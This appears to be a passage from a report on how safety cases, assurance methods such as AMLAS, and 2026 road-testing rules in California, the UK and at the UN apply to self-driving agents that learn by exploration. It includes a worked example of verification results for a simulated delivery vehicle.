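UL 4600, an American standard, describes what a safety case for a fully automated vehicle should contain. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design is inadequate, such as a lidar that cannot detect a glass door. An exploring agent's random actions are a deliberate part of its design, so the hazards they create are of this kind. Both standards would help the team write the invented safety case, but they are general frameworks, and the team would still have to decide how much exploration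 is acceptable.

According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, ISO/PAS 8800 applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series production road vehicles, and addresses the risk from their errors and inadequate outputs. A prototype still learning on a track is not a series production vehicle, but the standard would apply to a production car that later used the finished policy.

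Researchers at the University of York developed the AMLAS method for writing the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a written argument based on the evidence collected during that stage. If verification shows that the component breaks a requirement under some conditions, the team returns to an earlier stage and may collect new data, retrain the component or change the requirements.

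AMLAS was designed for networks that learn from a fixed set of examples. A reinforcement learning agent produces its own examples by acting, so there is no finished dataset to inspect. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the datasets with three plans. The training plan sets out how the agent will gather experience, for example which simulator it will use and when an episode ends. The internal test plan describes how the developers will check the trained agent. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers, who therefore cannot tune the agent to pass its tests.

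In their example, a simulated delivery vehicle has to reach a goal without running out of energy, while avoiding an obstacle and spending little time in unsafe zones. It learned with a penalty of 10 for each collision. The requirements were a success rate of at least 60%, no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and a collision rate of at most 10%.

| Test | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collided |
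|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' 1,000 trials | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Verifiers' 500 random trials | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Verifiers' 250 trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the first two tests but failed two of the three requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the stage that produced the plans. Random starting positions had not revealed the problem, which shows why a verifier should deliberately choose difficult situations.

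The pass marks are less reliable than they look. A vehicle with a true success rate of 59% would score at least 60.2% in more than one in five tests of 1,000 trials. The difference between 60% and the 57.6% in the difficult trials could also be due to chance. The 7.6% collision rate represents 19 collisions in 250 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. The requirement for unsafe zones limits the time in them to 20 steps, but the published results are averages, and an average of 15.5 steps can include many journeys with more than 20.

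Imrie and colleagues allow for further training on a physical vehicle after simulation. Their advice for this step covers whether the data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete, but does not include an argument that the training itself will be safe. A team could use their method to justify the policy produced by the invented run, but would need the separate safety case above to justify the run itself.

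### Road-testing rules in late 2026

California adopted new rules for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026. As Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* explains, a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to deploy its vehicles commercially. At each phase it must complete at least 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles or 500,000 for heavy ones. It must also submit a structured safety case covering hardware, software and readiness to operate.

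Meeting the mileage requirement is not enough to show that a car is safe. If a car drove 50,000 miles without a crash, the upper bound on its crash rate would be 6,000 per 100 million miles, about 32 times the rate of 190 reported crashes that Kalra and Paddock give for human drivers. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the safety case.

The new rules also expand collision reporting. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the department can now restrict a manufacturer's fleet size, locations, speed or weather conditions when public safety requires it. Such restrictions would suit exploration well, since a regulator could permit it only at low speed on a few roads. But none of these requirements depends on whether the policy is fixed or still learning. Fifty thousand miles driven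 by 200 successive policies would count the same as 50,000 miles driven by one, although they would provide much weaker evidence about the last policy.

In the UK, an organisation can run a trial on public roads without a permit as long as it obeys the law. The 2023 text of the Department for Transport's code, *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019), lists three main legal conditions: a roadworthy vehicle, insurance, and a driver or operator who is ready to take control, though not necessarily from inside the vehicle. The government updated the code on 24 June 2026 to simplify and clarify the requirements for safety drivers, according to the code's update history.

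The advice in the 2023 text most relevant to exploration is that every software revision should go through extensive, documented testing, typically on the bench and in simulation and then on a closed track, before it goes on a public road. If each update to a policy counts as a revision, an agent that retrains itself during a drive on public roads cannot follow this advice. It could still gather data on the road with a fixed policy, retrain later, and repeat the tests. The code has no guidance on how to treat the random actions that a fixed but exploring policy would take. It was also not written for private test tracks, so it does not cover the invented run, although organisers there are encouraged to consider its guidance.

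A separate British scheme permits pilot services without a safety driver. Its permit rules took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026). The government's draft safety principles for the later authorisation of self-driving vehicles are based on the standard of a careful and competent human driver, and consultation on them ran until 9 September 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). An agent that still has to learn which actions cause collisions could not meet that standard by itself.

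The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted its first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). There are two versions, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, for countries with different approval systems. The main requirements of the Global Technical Regulation, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), are that manufacturers operate a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, write a safety case, and monitor their vehicles after deployment. These requirements cover whether a finished system is safe enough to use, rather than how it may learn.

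The forum has been more explicit about systems that continue to change after approval. Its 2024 guidance recommends that software updates from AI should not significantly modify certified functions unless the manufacturer resumes certification, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024). GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that the representative of the carmakers' international association had accepted the same principle for online learning, in which a system keeps learning while in use, and agreed that a new version of AI software relevant to a vehicle's approval needs approval too. Under this principle, a car that learned significantly new behaviour on its owner's commute would need approval again.

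This may change. The work programme for the next phase of the UN rules includes software updates, systems that adapt their own parameters, and end-to-end AI, with draft amendments due by January 2029. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that regulators assess how a manufacturer manages its data, training, testing and changes, so that each updated model would not need a new approval. That would make frequent updates much easier, but it would also make safety depend on whether the manufacturer's own checks detect what each new version does differently. The last subclaim in the invented safety case relies on the assumption that they do, and could fail if that assumption is wrong.
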